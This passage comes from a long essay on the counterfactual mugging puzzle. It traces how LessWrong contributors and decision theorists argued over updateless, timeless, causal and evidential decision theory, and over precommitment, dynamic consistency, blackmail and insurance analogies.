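Many early readers said they would keep their money. One would have agreed to the bet while the chances were even, but saw no reason to agree once the chances were 1 and 0. This reader asked why anyone should stick to an agreement they had never made.

A defender of paying asked readers to imagine the opposite news. Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would refuse to pay $100 if asked. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Since you were just as likely to hear this as to be asked for the $100, you should want to be that sort of person, and such a person pays when asked.

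Another reader noticed that regret alone would also justify bad policies. Suppose the amounts were reversed, so that Omega gave $100 on heads to people who would hand over $10,000 on tails. Someone who missed the $100 would again wish they had been a payer, although being a payer would now lose $4,950 on average. The reply was that it matters how often each outcome occurs. If Omega asked for the $10,000 only one time in a billion, and otherwise gave $100 to anyone who would have handed it over, being willing to pay would be worth almost exactly $100. That reply is correct, but it makes the argument rest entirely on the expected value calculated before the toss. People who refuse to pay already accept that calculation but deny that it is the right one to use after the coin has landed.

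They can point to lotteries. Buying a ticket for less than its expected value makes sense before the draw. Once the ticket has lost, nobody would buy it, and nobody considers that inconsistent. But the comparison leaves out the predictor. An ordinary lottery doesn't withhold the prize from winners who would have refused to buy a losing ticket. If the organizers could identify those winners and did withhold their prizes, it would be worth being willing, before the draw, to buy a losing ticket, and anyone who then bought one would be in the same position as Nesov's agent.

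A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* offered a counterexample in which paying for a losing ticket seems natural. A company is selling a hundred tickets at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. It has sold ninety-eight, all losers, when its van reaches your house. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one of the last two tickets for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Most people who answered thought you owe him the money, and one pointed out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it.

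Other readers found two differences. You will go on living next to Bob and want similar favours from him in future, and it is unclear whether he would have kept the $10,000 if he had thought you wouldn't repay him. A more important difference seems to be that Bob lost money by acting on your behalf, and people commonly feel they should repay such a loss, whereas Omega has spent nothing. The case shows that it need not be absurd to pay for a gamble after learning that it failed, but it doesn't show that a selfish agent has a reason to pay, because feeling that you owe Bob something isn't a selfish reason.

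Several defenders of paying held that an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do. One reader tried to turn this into a rule that an agent should take any action to which its past self would have precommitted, given perfect knowledge and the agent's present preferences. The reader then saw that perfect knowledge would include knowing that the coin would land tails, and a past self that knew this would not have promised Omega anything. Under the amended rule, an agent should take an action if its past self could have learned some true fact that would have led it to precommit to that action.

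The rules of Omega's game and the result of the toss are both facts of that kind. A past self that had learned only the rules would have committed to paying, but one that had also learned the result would have committed to refusing. Someone who refuses to pay can therefore accept that one should act as one would have precommitted, and still ask what information the precommitment should be judged on. An objector in the same discussion asked this and thought the agent's actual information was the most natural choice. Other readers imagined a rival predictor that rewards only people who would refuse Omega, so that even before the toss the best commitment depends on which predictor the agent expects to meet.

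Some readers gave a reason to pay that needs no new principle. Suppose Omega predicts by running an exact copy of the agent, does so only after heads, and tells the copy that the coin landed tails. An agent that hears "tails" then can't tell whether it is the real agent after tails or the copy after heads. If it gives each an even chance, and if the copy cares about the real agent's money, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = +$4,950 even after the announcement. LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* accepts that CDT and EDT can lead an agent to pay in this way, so it assumes that the agent gives no probability to being inside Omega's simulation. The usual convention that Omega's models have no experiences also rules out that possibility. One reader suggested that Omega doesn't need a copy, since it might only have to check which decision theory the agent follows.

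Readers also tested the willingness to pay by raising the stakes. In one variant, Omega would have explained how to build safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed the other way, and it now asks the agent to murder fifteen people. A defender of paying replied that an agent in that position is more likely to have gone mad than to have met Omega. This is sensible, but someone else pointed out that it applies just as well to a request for $100. If the agent is certain that Omega is genuine and follows the expected-value calculation from before the toss, it must accept any sacrifice for a large enough prize.

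### Where separability fails

The derivation from the planning literature shows exactly what is unusual about Omega's request. Updating and then choosing yields the best policy as long as each planned act appears in only one term of the policy's value. In counterfactual mugging the agent has nothing to decide after heads, and that value is

V(π) = 0.5 × u(π(tails), tails) + 0.5 × u(π(tails), heads)

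The act planned for tails, π(tails), appears in both terms. If it is "pay", the tails term is −$50 and the heads term is +$5,000. If it is "refuse", both are zero. An agent that maximizes only the tails term refuses, which saves $50 in that term but loses $5,000 in the heads term.

The derivation fails only at the step that allows the agent to choose its act after tails without considering how that act affects its payoff after heads. The agent still has coherent probabilities, should still be certain of tails once an honest Omega has announced tails, and can still value policies by their expected utility.

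I. J. Good's result about free information fails for the same reason. Suppose Omega lets the agent choose whether to hear the result before answering, and the agent understands how its answer bears on Omega's prediction. If it answers without hearing the result, it should agree to pay, and the game has an expected value of $4,950. If it hears the result first, updates and then picks the best remaining act, it will refuse to pay after tails. Omega will have foreseen this, so the game is worth nothing. Before the toss, such an agent should be willing to spend up to $4,950 to avoid hearing the result.

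### Why timeless decision theory does not pay

An agent must recognize the link between its answer and Omega's prediction before it can act on it, and CDT doesn't help it do so. By 2009 Yudkowsky was developing a replacement, timeless decision theory (TDT). His one-sentence version in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) is to choose as though controlling the output of the abstract computation that one's decision carries out. If Omega predicts an agent by working through the same computation, the agent should treat its choice as determining the prediction too. In Newcomb's problem, a TDT agent takes one box because it reasons that if its computation yields "one box", Omega's model of it has done the same, so the million dollars is there.

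In the July post *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) listed a version of counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks for $1,000, among the problems for which he had no general theory. One might nevertheless expect the same agent to pay, because Omega's prediction again depends on the agent's computation.

TDT falls short because the agent still updates before it chooses. When it learns that it lost the toss, it lowers the probability of having won to zero. It can still treat its computation as controlling what Omega would have done after a win, but it now gives that outcome no weight. It therefore values paying at 1 × (−$100) + 0 × $10,000, and refuses. Newcomb's problem doesn't expose this weakness, because the agent there chooses before it sees inside the opaque box.

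The same post describes a related dilemma from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, in which the agent can see into the box that may contain a million dollars. Omega fills it only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone whether it looked full or empty, and Omega errs 1% of the time. If the other box holds the usual $1,000, an agent that would leave it in either case finds the million 99% of the time and can expect $990,000. An agent that would take only the full box, but would take the $1,000 if the million were missing, finds the million just 1% of the time. Its expected gain is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. Once again, what the agent would do after seeing one result affects how often it sees the other. After it sees the empty box and updates, the agent gains nothing by leaving the $1,000.

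### Wei Dai's proposal

In August 2009 Wei Dai, another contributor to LessWrong, saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish his theory soon, so he assembled an alternative from ideas discussed on the forum and some of his own. It came to be called updateless decision theory (UDT). In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S. The algorithm receives an input X, which contains all its memories and perceptions, and must return an output Y.

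If S returns Y on input X, any program that calls S with X will receive Y and continue from there. The choice of output also affects programs that never call S but contain something logically equivalent to it, such as a predictor's accurate model. Wei Dai then treats the physical world as a program that contains S. An agent that is unsure which world it lives in has a list of such programs, with a weight for each and a utility for each way the program might run. Given X, the algorithm estimates how the programs would run for each output S could return, and picks the output with the highest expected utility.

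Wei Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. In his program the agent pays on heads, but for simplicity this section keeps Nesov's labels, under which it pays on tails. The agent starts with $100 and receives the input "tails". It cares equally about two runs of the world program, one for each side of the coin, and gives each a weight of one half. In the tails run, the program takes $100 if S returns "give $100" for the input "tails". In the heads run, the program runs Omega's prediction of what S would return for "tails", without ever giving S that input, and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". S therefore has to analyze Omega's prediction routine to work out how closely the prediction would follow S's own output. If it follows perfectly, the comparison is as follows.

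| Output for the input "tails" | Final balance in the tails run | Final balance in the heads run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying is better by $4,950, the same figure as before the toss. If the prediction is right with probability p, paying is again better only when p exceeds 0.505.

The algorithm uses the announcement of tails to identify which input it has received, and it might return something quite different for another input. It is "updateless" in that it never gives the heads run a weight of zero, but it doesn't ignore or forget what it has heard. If a program neither calls S with the present input nor contains anything that depends on S's output for that input, the choice makes no difference there, and the algorithm can leave that program out of the comparison.

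Wei Dai's second example shows how ordinary updating reappears. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. The agent watches the balls come out one at a time and states a probability for red before each draw. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn, so on average it does best by stating the true proportion. It should answer 5/10 for the first ball and, if that ball is red, 4/9 for the second. A Bayesian would give the same numbers, but the UDT agent gets them by choosing the outputs with the highest average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out. The two methods agree because the score after one sequence of colours never depends on what the agent would have said after another. This separability fails in Omega's bet, but the same UDT procedure handles both cases.

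Wei Dai acknowledged two open problems in his proposal. The first was how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims an agent can't prove, which it needs because it usually can't work out everything that follows from its returning a given output. He assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would supply these probabilities. The second was how to translate what someone wants in the physical world into preferences about how programs run. Both are easy in counterfactual mugging, since the world program has only a few lines and the agent wants money.

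The proposal also assumes that the agent still cares about the heads run after learning that it is in the tails run. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* made a similar point about an agent built for a world in which the coin had already come up tails. If its prior and utilities leave out the possibility of heads, it has no reason to pay. Someone can therefore refuse to pay without making a mistake in logic or probability. He may only deny that he should care what happens to his money in a case that he knows did not arise. UDT describes how an agent that does care should choose, but it doesn't give him a reason to care.

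### When other agents would have bound themselves

Another argument for paying came from a commenter who worked on AI systems that remain stable when they modify themselves. The commenter argued that any agent that refuses in situations like this will rewrite itself into one that pays, and so spent little time on decision theories that are unstable in this way. Whether an agent would rewrite itself depends on when it gets the chance. *Updateless Decision Theory* analyzes this timing, assuming that Omega scans the agent at some moment and bases its prediction on the scan.

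| Theory the agent follows | Would bind itself to pay before the scan | Would do so after the scan, before hearing the result | Pays after hearing that it has lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Yes | No | No |
| EDT | Yes | Yes | No |
| UDT | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent will bind itself to pay only while it can still affect the prediction, so after the scan it will refuse even if the coin is still in the air. An EDT agent can still treat its agreement as evidence that the scan predicted it would pay, which is good news until it learns that the coin landed tails. The entry notes that this relies on the agent taking its choice to be correlated with Omega's model, a standard assumption that an EDT agent doesn't have to accept.

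So CDT and EDT agents would, at some point, have wanted to become agents that pay. That gives an agent's designer, or an agent with advance notice, a good reason to prefer a policy of paying. Nesov's agent had no notice, and by the time Omega speaks to it, neither CDT nor EDT gives it a reason to adopt that policy.

### The repair of 2010

Wei Dai's 2009 algorithm picks the best output for the input it actually received. In February 2010 he published a correction, because an agent that works this way can fail to coordinate with itself. *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with a game in which someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The person offering the choice also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and the agent gets nothing if the two choices differ.

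Suppose the coin lands heads. The original algorithm chooses only its output for "heads" and estimates its output for "tails". Let r be the probability it assigns to taking the $20 after tails. Taking the $20 now is worth 20r and taking the $10 is worth 10(1 − r), so it will take the $10 if r is below one third. After tails it would reason in the same way about heads. An agent that starts out thinking it is likely to choose $10 will therefore do so whether the coin lands heads or tails, as it expected.

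The corrected version, UDT 1.1, compares complete policies. Let o be the input and π a policy. The difference is then

UDT 1.0: return the act a that maximizes E[U given that S returns a for the input o]

UDT 1.1: find the policy π that maximizes E[U given that S follows π], then return π(o)

The coin game has four policies. Taking $10 either way is worth $10, taking $20 either way is worth $20, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. A UDT 1.1 agent finds the best policy and takes the $20, whichever side it sees. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* had already come close to this idea. It proposed that, if the algorithm's creator had enough time to write an enormous table of the best output for every input, the algorithm should return the table's entry for the input it received.

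The correction makes no difference to counterfactual mugging, where the agent has only one input to respond to, but it brings UDT very close to Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which he developed from a quite different problem, that of Eve and the apple. Both theories fill the gap that Greene found in resolute choice, because neither requires the agent to have made a resolution.

Choosing by policy also matters when there is no coin. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose she would lose 10 from a theft and another 30 from carrying out the threat. Suppose also that Bob judges people well, and has a 50% chance of stealing from someone who would let it go but only a 5% chance of stealing from someone who would retaliate. Alice's average loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5 if she lets thefts go and 0.05 × 40 = 2 if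 she retaliates. Under UDT she should be a person who retaliates, even after a theft, when retaliating will only add to her losses. Standard game theory rules out such threats, on the ground that a rational person would not carry them out once they had failed. The theory that gets an agent $10,000 from Omega thus also recommends taking revenge when doing so leaves the agent worse off.

### Which principle to give up

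In November 2009 Wei Dai raised the general issue in the title of another post, *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?* Economists had already worked out many of the reasons for updating. Ghirardato's *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002) gives axioms for an agent's preferences, before and after it learns something, that lead to both expected utility and Bayesian updating. The paper is about how these relate to dynamic consistency and to a principle economists call consequentialism.

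Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. Consequentialism, in the technical sense used here, means that once an agent has learned E, its preferences between plans depend only on what those plans bring about if E is true.

It is easy to see how the two principles lead to conditioning. Take two plans, f and g, with the same results whenever E is false. Judged in advance, the difference between their values comes entirely from the states in which E is true:

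V(f) − V(g) = Σ over s in E of P(s) × [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))]

To keep the same preference after learning E, the agent must rank the plans by the sign of this sum. Dividing every P(s) by P(E) doesn't change the sign, and P(s) / P(E) is the probability of s given E. An agent that keeps its earlier ranking therefore chooses as if it had conditioned on E. Consequentialism extends the result to plans that differ when E is false, because a consequentialist agent disregards those differences.

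In counterfactual mugging, let E be the coin landing tails. The plan to pay loses $100 if E is true and gains $10,000 if E is false, while the plan to refuse brings nothing in either case, so the plans differ even when E is false. Once the agent learns that E is true, consequentialism requires it to refuse, since paying would only lose $100. Dynamic consistency requires it to pay, because it would have chosen that plan in advance, so it can't satisfy both. A UDT agent gives up consequentialism, and an agent that updates and refuses gives up dynamic consistency.

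The axioms alone don't determine which of them to give up. Consequentialism is attractive because it seems pointless to pay for something that didn't happen, and later critics called paying irrational mainly for the same reason. Dynamic consistency is attractive because an agent without it makes plans it won't carry out, and Omega can predict this.

An agent that refuses may still satisfy a weaker form of dynamic consistency. Economists often state the principle only for plans that have the same results when E is false, and the derivation of conditioning requires no more than that. This weaker form does not apply to Omega's request, because under Omega's rule for awarding the $10,000, the agent cannot change what it does after tails without also changing its prospects after heads.

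## 2012: does the order in which the bet and the result are told change the right answer?

The contributor who wrote the three dialogues of 2012 suspected that the one-sentence dialogue was confusing because Omega announces the result and offers the bet at the same time. The contributor proposed that whenever news and a bet arrive together, the agent should condition on the news before examining the bet. An agent that follows this rule hears "heads", becomes certain of it and refuses to pay, just as it does in the result-first dialogue. The contributor then asked whether such an agent would win more.

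The answer depends on what Omega would have done if the coin had landed tails, which the dialogues leave out. Once that is settled, one can list the agent's policies and calculate what each is worth before the toss.

### The policies and their values

In the offer-first dialogue, the agent answers before it knows the result, so the same answer applies whether the coin lands heads or tails, and accepting is worth +$450.

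In the result-first dialogue, the agent can give one answer after "heads" and another after "tails". Suppose Omega makes the offer whichever way the coin lands, and each payment depends only on the agent's answer to the result it has just heard. The best policy is to refuse on heads and accept on tails. It is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500, which is $50 more than always accepting, because it saves $100 half the time.

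The one-sentence dialogue becomes counterfactual mugging if Omega pays the $1,000 after tails only to an agent that would have paid $100 after heads. For simplicity, this comparison assumes that an agent must still say yes after tails to collect the money.

| Answer on heads | Answer on tails | Offer first | Result first, separate payments | Result first, tails payment tied to the answer on heads |
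|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | +$450 | +$450 | +$450 |
| Refuse | Accept | not available | +$500 | $0 |
| Accept | Refuse | not available | −$50 | −$50 |
| Refuse | Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With separate payments, even an agent that could bind itself before the toss would bind itself to refuse on heads. An agent therefore gets the same answer whether it acts as it would have precommitted or uses all its information, so updateless and updating agents both refuse. The two approaches conflict only in the last column, where the tie makes the $500 policy worthless and leaves "always accept" as the best policy available.

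Order therefore matters only because hearing the result before answering lets the agent tailor its answer to it, which is worth $50 if the payments are separate. The order of Omega's sentences makes no further difference. If Omega explained the tied terms first and then announced heads, the last column would still apply, as long as the agent answered after the announcement.

A fairly small chance that Omega checks what the agent would have done on heads is enough to cancel the advantage of tailoring. Suppose that after tails Omega checks with probability k and otherwise pays anyone who accepts. Refusing on heads and accepting on tails is then worth $500 × (1 − k), while always accepting is still worth $450. The agent should therefore pay on heads if k exceeds 0.1.

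One commenter thought that the result-first and one-sentence dialogues were equivalent, and that both left out Omega's promise to make the same offer after tails. The commenter argued that, with this promise, the bet favours agents that don't update in the usual way. The dialogues do leave the promise out, but adding it doesn't by itself justify paying. If Omega makes the same offer after either result and pays according to the answer it then receives, the agent should refuse on heads. The agent has a reason to pay only if its answer on heads also affects what it gets on tails.

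A card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the same kind of tie, although nobody in it announces a prediction. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she can show it to Bob or keep it hidden. Bob, who reasons well about her, then states his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If Alice has a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will conclude that any card she hides is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she gets a high one. Her average loss is then 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents. If she always hides her card, Bob can only say 0.5, and she loses 25 cents each time.

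Once Alice has seen a low card, hiding it costs her 25 cents and gains her nothing, since hiding it would have helped only if the card had been high. *Embedded Agency* treats the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Here, Alice's choice with a low card affects her result with a high one because Bob can draw conclusions from her silence, a much more ordinary ability than Omega's foresight.

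### Testing the rule "condition first"

The contributor defended the rule on the grounds that it would protect an agent from losing bets while leaving it free to accept winning ones, and thought a theory that did this and otherwise behaved like timeless decision theory would be even better. But refusing on heads and accepting on tails is worth $500 only if the payments are separate. If they are tied, the policy is worth nothing, because Omega will have foreseen that the agent would refuse on heads and won't pay it when it accepts on tails.

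If an agent conditions before it chooses, choosing a whole policy does not help, because the agent still gives the $1,000 no weight, just as a TDT agent does. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the term "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection" for this reason.

An agent without the rule can still refuse some losing bets on known facts, though the contributor feared it would have to accept them all. Suppose somebody offers an updateless agent a bet on last night's football match, and the agent knows that the team it would be backing lost. If its answer affects nothing except this bet, accepting only when that team has won is a better policy than always accepting, so the agent refuses.

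An updateless agent also refuses many tied bets. If it would pay c dollars on heads and receive G dollars on tails, agreeing is worth 0.5 × (G − c) before the toss, so it should refuse whenever the prize is smaller than the payment. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined Omega saying that, because of a quirk in the agent's brain, it would have precommitted to staking $100 against $46.32 if asked, and that it has now lost. Another reader replied that what the quirk would have led to was irrelevant. An updateless agent would also ignore the quirk and refuse to pay, because a policy of honouring such bets is worth 0.5 × $46.32 − 0.5 × $100 = −$26.84. It follows the best policy, which can differ from what somebody could have talked it into.

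Blackmail is a less obvious test, because the rule exposes an agent to losses it could have avoided. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a blackmailer who has obtained an agent's source code, can predict whether the agent would pay, and releases a damaging virus only if it would. Suppose the demand is for $100 and the virus will otherwise do $150 of damage. An agent that conditions on the virus's release before choosing sees that paying saves $50, and pays. The blackmailer released the virus because it predicted this. An agent that would refuse even after the virus was released never receives the demand and loses nothing.

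So the updating agent turns Omega down and pays the blackmailer, while the updateless agent does the opposite. In both cases the updating agent picks the better act for its situation, but being disposed to choose that way makes its prospects worse. A rule meant to protect an agent from unfavourable offers can therefore attract them if whoever makes them can predict the agent's response.

### When Omega makes offers only after heads

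The commenters' most important objection concerned the offer rule, by which Omega decides for each result whether to make an offer or a payment. In the contributor's dialogues, Omega might approach people only when it already knew that the coin had landed heads. The contributor replied that this was deliberate, because an agent in a single encounter doesn't know the offer rule. Another commenter pointed out that the agent does know it in counterfactual mugging, since Omega truthfully tells the agent what would have happened after the other result. The contributor then conceded that without this information it wasn't clear what the agent should do.

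Even if the agent knows that Omega is honest, it also needs to know how Omega chooses when to speak. A predictor that waits for heads and then promises $1,000 for tails never has to lie, because it never has to keep the promise. One commenter suggested that it might be better to imagine Omega as a stable, fully understood physical process, so that nobody has to guess at its motives.

A simple model shows how much the offer rule matters. Let h be the probability that Omega asks for the $100 if the coin lands heads, and t the probability that it pays a would-be payer the $1,000 if the coin lands tails. Suppose also that it never pays anyone who would refuse. Being willing to pay is then worth

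0.5 × t × $1,000 − 0.5 × h × $100 = $500t − $50h

Refusing has an expected value of $0, so the agent should pay if t is greater than a tenth of h. If Omega always asks after heads and always pays after tails, then h = t = 1, and a policy of paying gains the familiar $450 on average. If Omega always asks after heads but pays after tails only half the time, the policy still gains $200 on average. If it always asks after heads but never pays after tails, the policy loses $50 on average.

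Usually the agent will be unsure which sort of predictor it has met. Let w be the probability that Omega is even-handed, with h = t = 1, and suppose that it is otherwise a hustler who turns up only after heads and never pays anybody. Paying is then worth

w × $450 + (1 − w) × (−$50) = $500w − $50

which is positive when w exceeds 0.1. The request itself tells the agent nothing about which predictor it faces, because both kinds always ask after heads. Conditioning on heads and on the request therefore leaves w where it was. What matters is how many of the requests come from each kind, and the agent breaks even with nine hustlers' requests for every even-handed one. If hustlers are much busier than even-handed predictors, w should be low even if there are few of them.

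The threshold is low because the prize is ten times the payment. For a prize of G and a payment of c, the agent should pay if w exceeds c/G. With Nesov's $10,000 prize, the agent would break even if there were one chance in a hundred that Omega is even-handed. Since w is the agent's probability that this particular offer is genuine, it should fall as the promised prize becomes less believable. Otherwise, a hustler could exploit the agent by promising an enormous prize at no cost.

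The same suspicion had come up in the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*. One reader noted that Omega might know in advance how the coin would land, and another replied that Omega must then decide whether to offer the bet without using that knowledge. A sceptic asked why a predictor that wanted money would ever toss a coin that was going to make it pay, if it could foresee something as complicated as a person. The defence was that even hand-picked results would do no harm, provided the agent had no reason to think one more likely than the other. That is correct, but if the predictor profits from heads, the agent has a reason to expect heads.

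A related LessWrong post from August 2009, *dont be pathologically mugged*, describes an Omega that sets a series of decision puzzles and secretly gives a huge bonus to anyone who gets them all wrong, unless they would have failed on purpose had they known about the bonus. The writer feared that a theory tuned to win in ever stranger cases would do badly in normal ones. One reader replied that this predictor isn't Omega, because it hides a whole category of payoffs and Omega is stipulated to leave out nothing important. Another observed that for any decision method, someone can invent a problem in which it does badly.

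One commenter on that post advised starting from the belief that a supposed Omega is a human trying to fool you. The agent should give a probability to each way the stranger might behave, including paying as promised, ignoring the agent's decision, and not paying, then choose the decision method with the highest expected utility. In the model above, a fraud who never pays has the same effect as a hustler who tells the truth, so w can cover both. For a stranger in the street, w is surely far below 0.1, so refusing is the right policy even for an updateless agent.

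Here the contributor's rule has an advantage. In a world full of hustlers, an updateless agent that sets w at 0.5 loses $100 every time one approaches it after heads, while an agent that conditions first loses nothing. But the agent that conditions first also earns nothing from an even-handed Omega, however certain it is that it has met one.

A rival predictor that rewards refusal changes the calculation in another way. In the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader described a box from which one of two predictors will emerge. With probability p it is "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Otherwise it is Omega, which plays its usual game with a $10,000 prize and a $100 payment. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better when p is below about 0.33. (A reader who worked this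 out got 9/29, or 0.31, having put the payment at $1,000.)

That reader later saw that a response to Omega can matter even in worlds where Omega never appears, because No-mega pays according to how the agent would have treated Omega. The reader had at first thought it could matter only in worlds where Omega appears.

### What an updating agent would pay to be bound, or not to hear

An updating agent may learn of the tied offer before the toss. If it understands the tie and believes that Omega is even-handed, it can predict that it will refuse once it hears "heads", and that Omega will therefore give it nothing after tails. The game is then worth $0 to it. If it could bind itself to pay, the game would be worth $450, so it should pay up to $450 for a way to do so. If it owed this fee only after heads, it should agree to as much as $900, since it would owe the fee only half the time. If it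 doubts that Omega is even-handed, binding is worth $500w − $50, or $200 when w is 0.5.

The agent should also pay up to $450 to answer before hearing the result, which would turn the game into the offer-first version. With separate payments, it should instead pay up to $50 to hear the result first. The announcement is true and easily understood in both cases, but its value to the agent depends on the offer rule.

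In the second case, I. J. Good's theorem about free information fails, as it does in counterfactual mugging. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists dynamic consistency among the theorem's conditions, and the updating agent does not meet that condition here. An updateless agent, which does meet it, will pay after hearing "heads", so the game is worth $450 to it whether or not it hears the result.

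*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) contains a parallel result for agents that use a set of probability distributions and judge each plan by its lowest expected value across the set. If such an agent can still act as it would have without the information, free information can't lower the value of its position. If it must act on what it observes, free information can leave it worse off. Omega's coin has known odds, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but the updating agent has a similar problem. It can't rely on itself to follow "Pay whatever I hear," which is worth $450 in the tied game.

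*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes the same kind of purchase in the blackmail problem. If an agent's source code is about to be stolen, a theory that evaluates single acts can itself advise the agent to pay for the chance to precommit to refusing blackmail. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that an agent that already acts as it would ideally have precommitted to act gets the same outcomes without paying.

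### Going back on an accepted bet

Even the offer-first dialogue assumes that an agent that accepts and loses will pay. One commenter continued the dialogue with an agent that follows causal decision theory, which accepts before the toss, hears that it has lost, and refuses to pay. The commenter added that Omega would foresee this and never bet with such an agent unless the agent had some way to commit itself.

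An agent that accepts and then goes back on its word is following the policy of refusing on heads and accepting on tails. This policy is worth $500 if Omega ignores it and nothing if Omega foresees it and declines to bet. An offer-first bet without enforcement can therefore have the payoffs of either version of the result-first bet, depending on how Omega treats people who won't pay. A court or a deposit would prevent the agent from following this policy, which justifies the offer-first column of the table.

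Another reply was that the agent would refuse only if it knew that Omega wouldn't retaliate. The risk of retaliation gives even an updating agent a reason to pay. If refusing carries a probability r of a penalty worth L dollars, the agent should pay whenever r × L exceeds $100. But this risk changes the problem, because paying then benefits the agent even after heads, and no special theory is needed to recommend it.

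The contributor complained that the commenter was assuming too much about Omega's motives, since an agent that doesn't pay when it loses does strictly better if the bets are unrelated. The contributor accepted that trustworthiness helps in some settings, such as cooperation between agents, dealings with a predictor that rewards it, and Parfit's traveller in the desert. This seems right and agrees with the table, where refusing on heads is $50 better if nothing connects the payments and $450 worse if Omega ties them together.

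A commenter on the dialogues proposed judging a decision theory by the total utility it brings over a lifetime, and thought that this favoured agents that don't update. Repetition alone doesn't have that effect. Over a hundred rounds with separate payments, an agent that refuses on heads and accepts on tails can expect $50,000, while one that always accepts can expect $45,000. If Omega ties the payments, the first agent can expect nothing and the second still $45,000. Adding up the rounds makes the difference larger, but the offer rule determines which agent comes out ahead.

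Repetition can, however, create a link between paying and future gains where there was none. Suppose that Omega repeats the offer-first bet until the agent fails to pay, and that after each round there is a probability d of another. An agent that always pays can expect d / (1 − d) further rounds, worth an average of $450 each. After losing, it should pay the $100 if those rounds are worth more than that, which they are whenever d exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. An updating agent can follow this reasoning because the rounds it would forfeit by refusing are still in the future.

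This may be why people find it easier to pay when they imagine Omega as someone they meet regularly. The old LessWrong wiki's entry on the puzzle, *Counterfactual Mugging*, notes that intuitions shift with the phrasing, and cites Yudkowsky's suggestion to treat Omega as a regular part of the environment. Nesov stipulated a single meeting, so the intuition that one should pay a regular visitor gives little support for paying his Omega.

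### Is it like buying insurance?

In the discussion of *dont be pathologically mugged*, a commenter imagined an insurer who asks a householder for $1,000 and explains that his house isn't going to burn down in the coming year. If the insurer had found that it would, it would have paid him $300,000, but only if he was the sort of person who pays $1,000 in every safe year. The commenter thought that all insurance could be described this way.

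Others objected that real insurers don't predict how a customer would have behaved, but ask for $1,000 every year before anyone knows whether there will be a fire. Nesov said the difference was in the customer's probabilities. Someone buying insurance still thinks the house might burn down, whereas an agent facing Omega has to pay after the possibility it was insuring has been ruled out.

The commenter answered that people don't regret buying insurance when they learn that the year was safe, so they shouldn't base the purchase on that later knowledge either. But as another reader pointed out, he doesn't regret buying insurance because it was the best choice given what he knew at the time, and he wouldn't have bought it if he had known that he would make no claim. His lack of regret shows that it was sensible to pay before he knew the result, but not that he should pay once he knows it.

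Ordinary insurance is therefore like the offer-first dialogue. A policy that charges $1,000 for $300,000 of cover breaks even on average if the chance of a fire is one in 300, and a householder who dislikes risk may reasonably buy it when the chance is smaller. An insurer who asked for a premium after a safe year, without any prior agreement, would be like Omega in the result-first dialogue, and the householder should refuse to pay unless something linked the payments.

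The commenter was right about one important similarity, which is that nobody can have insurance only in the years when it pays. In the commenter's daydream, a man whose house has just suffered a disaster visits a company that has never insured him. The staff explain that they pay only policyholders, so he offers them a month's premium. He is trying to refuse insurance in safe years and accept it in bad ones. The company prevents this by collecting premiums before anyone knows the result, whereas Omega can collect afterwards because it foresees who would pay.

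A closer parallel would be a mutual society that collected at the end of the year. Suppose it has 300 households, one house burns down each year, and the other 299 households contribute about $1,003 each to raise $300,000. There is no contract, but the members know one another well, and they help a victim only if they are confident that he would have contributed if someone else's house had burned. A member whose house is still standing in December receives much the same request as the agent in the one-sentence dialogue. He will normally pay because he wants to be covered next year. If he is about to move abroad and will never need the society again, the only remaining argument for paying is that people who would pay in his position were better protected in January.

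## 2012–2018: bets on facts the agent could have calculated

An agent that can multiply can calculate a product from what it already knows, but it can't work out how a hidden coin landed just by thinking. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) gives the third digit of 758,439 × 990,452 a 50% chance of being odd, which seems reasonable for anyone who hasn't done the calculation. Multiplying by hand takes a few minutes and gives 751,197,424,428, so the third digit is necessarily 1.

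Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. The usual rules of probability don't allow it. If the axioms of arithmetic imply that a digit is odd, then "odd" must be at least as probable as the axioms, so an agent that is certain of the axioms must also be certain that the digit is odd. Theorists call an agent that meets this requirement logically omniscient, and nobody comes close to meeting it. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan 2016) introduces the subject by asking for the 10^100th digit of pi, and the sensible response is to spread one's probability over the ten possible digits.

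An agent offered a bet on a digit might therefore "already have the information" in the sense that it could calculate the answer or that it has done so. It can get from the first state to the second just by thinking.

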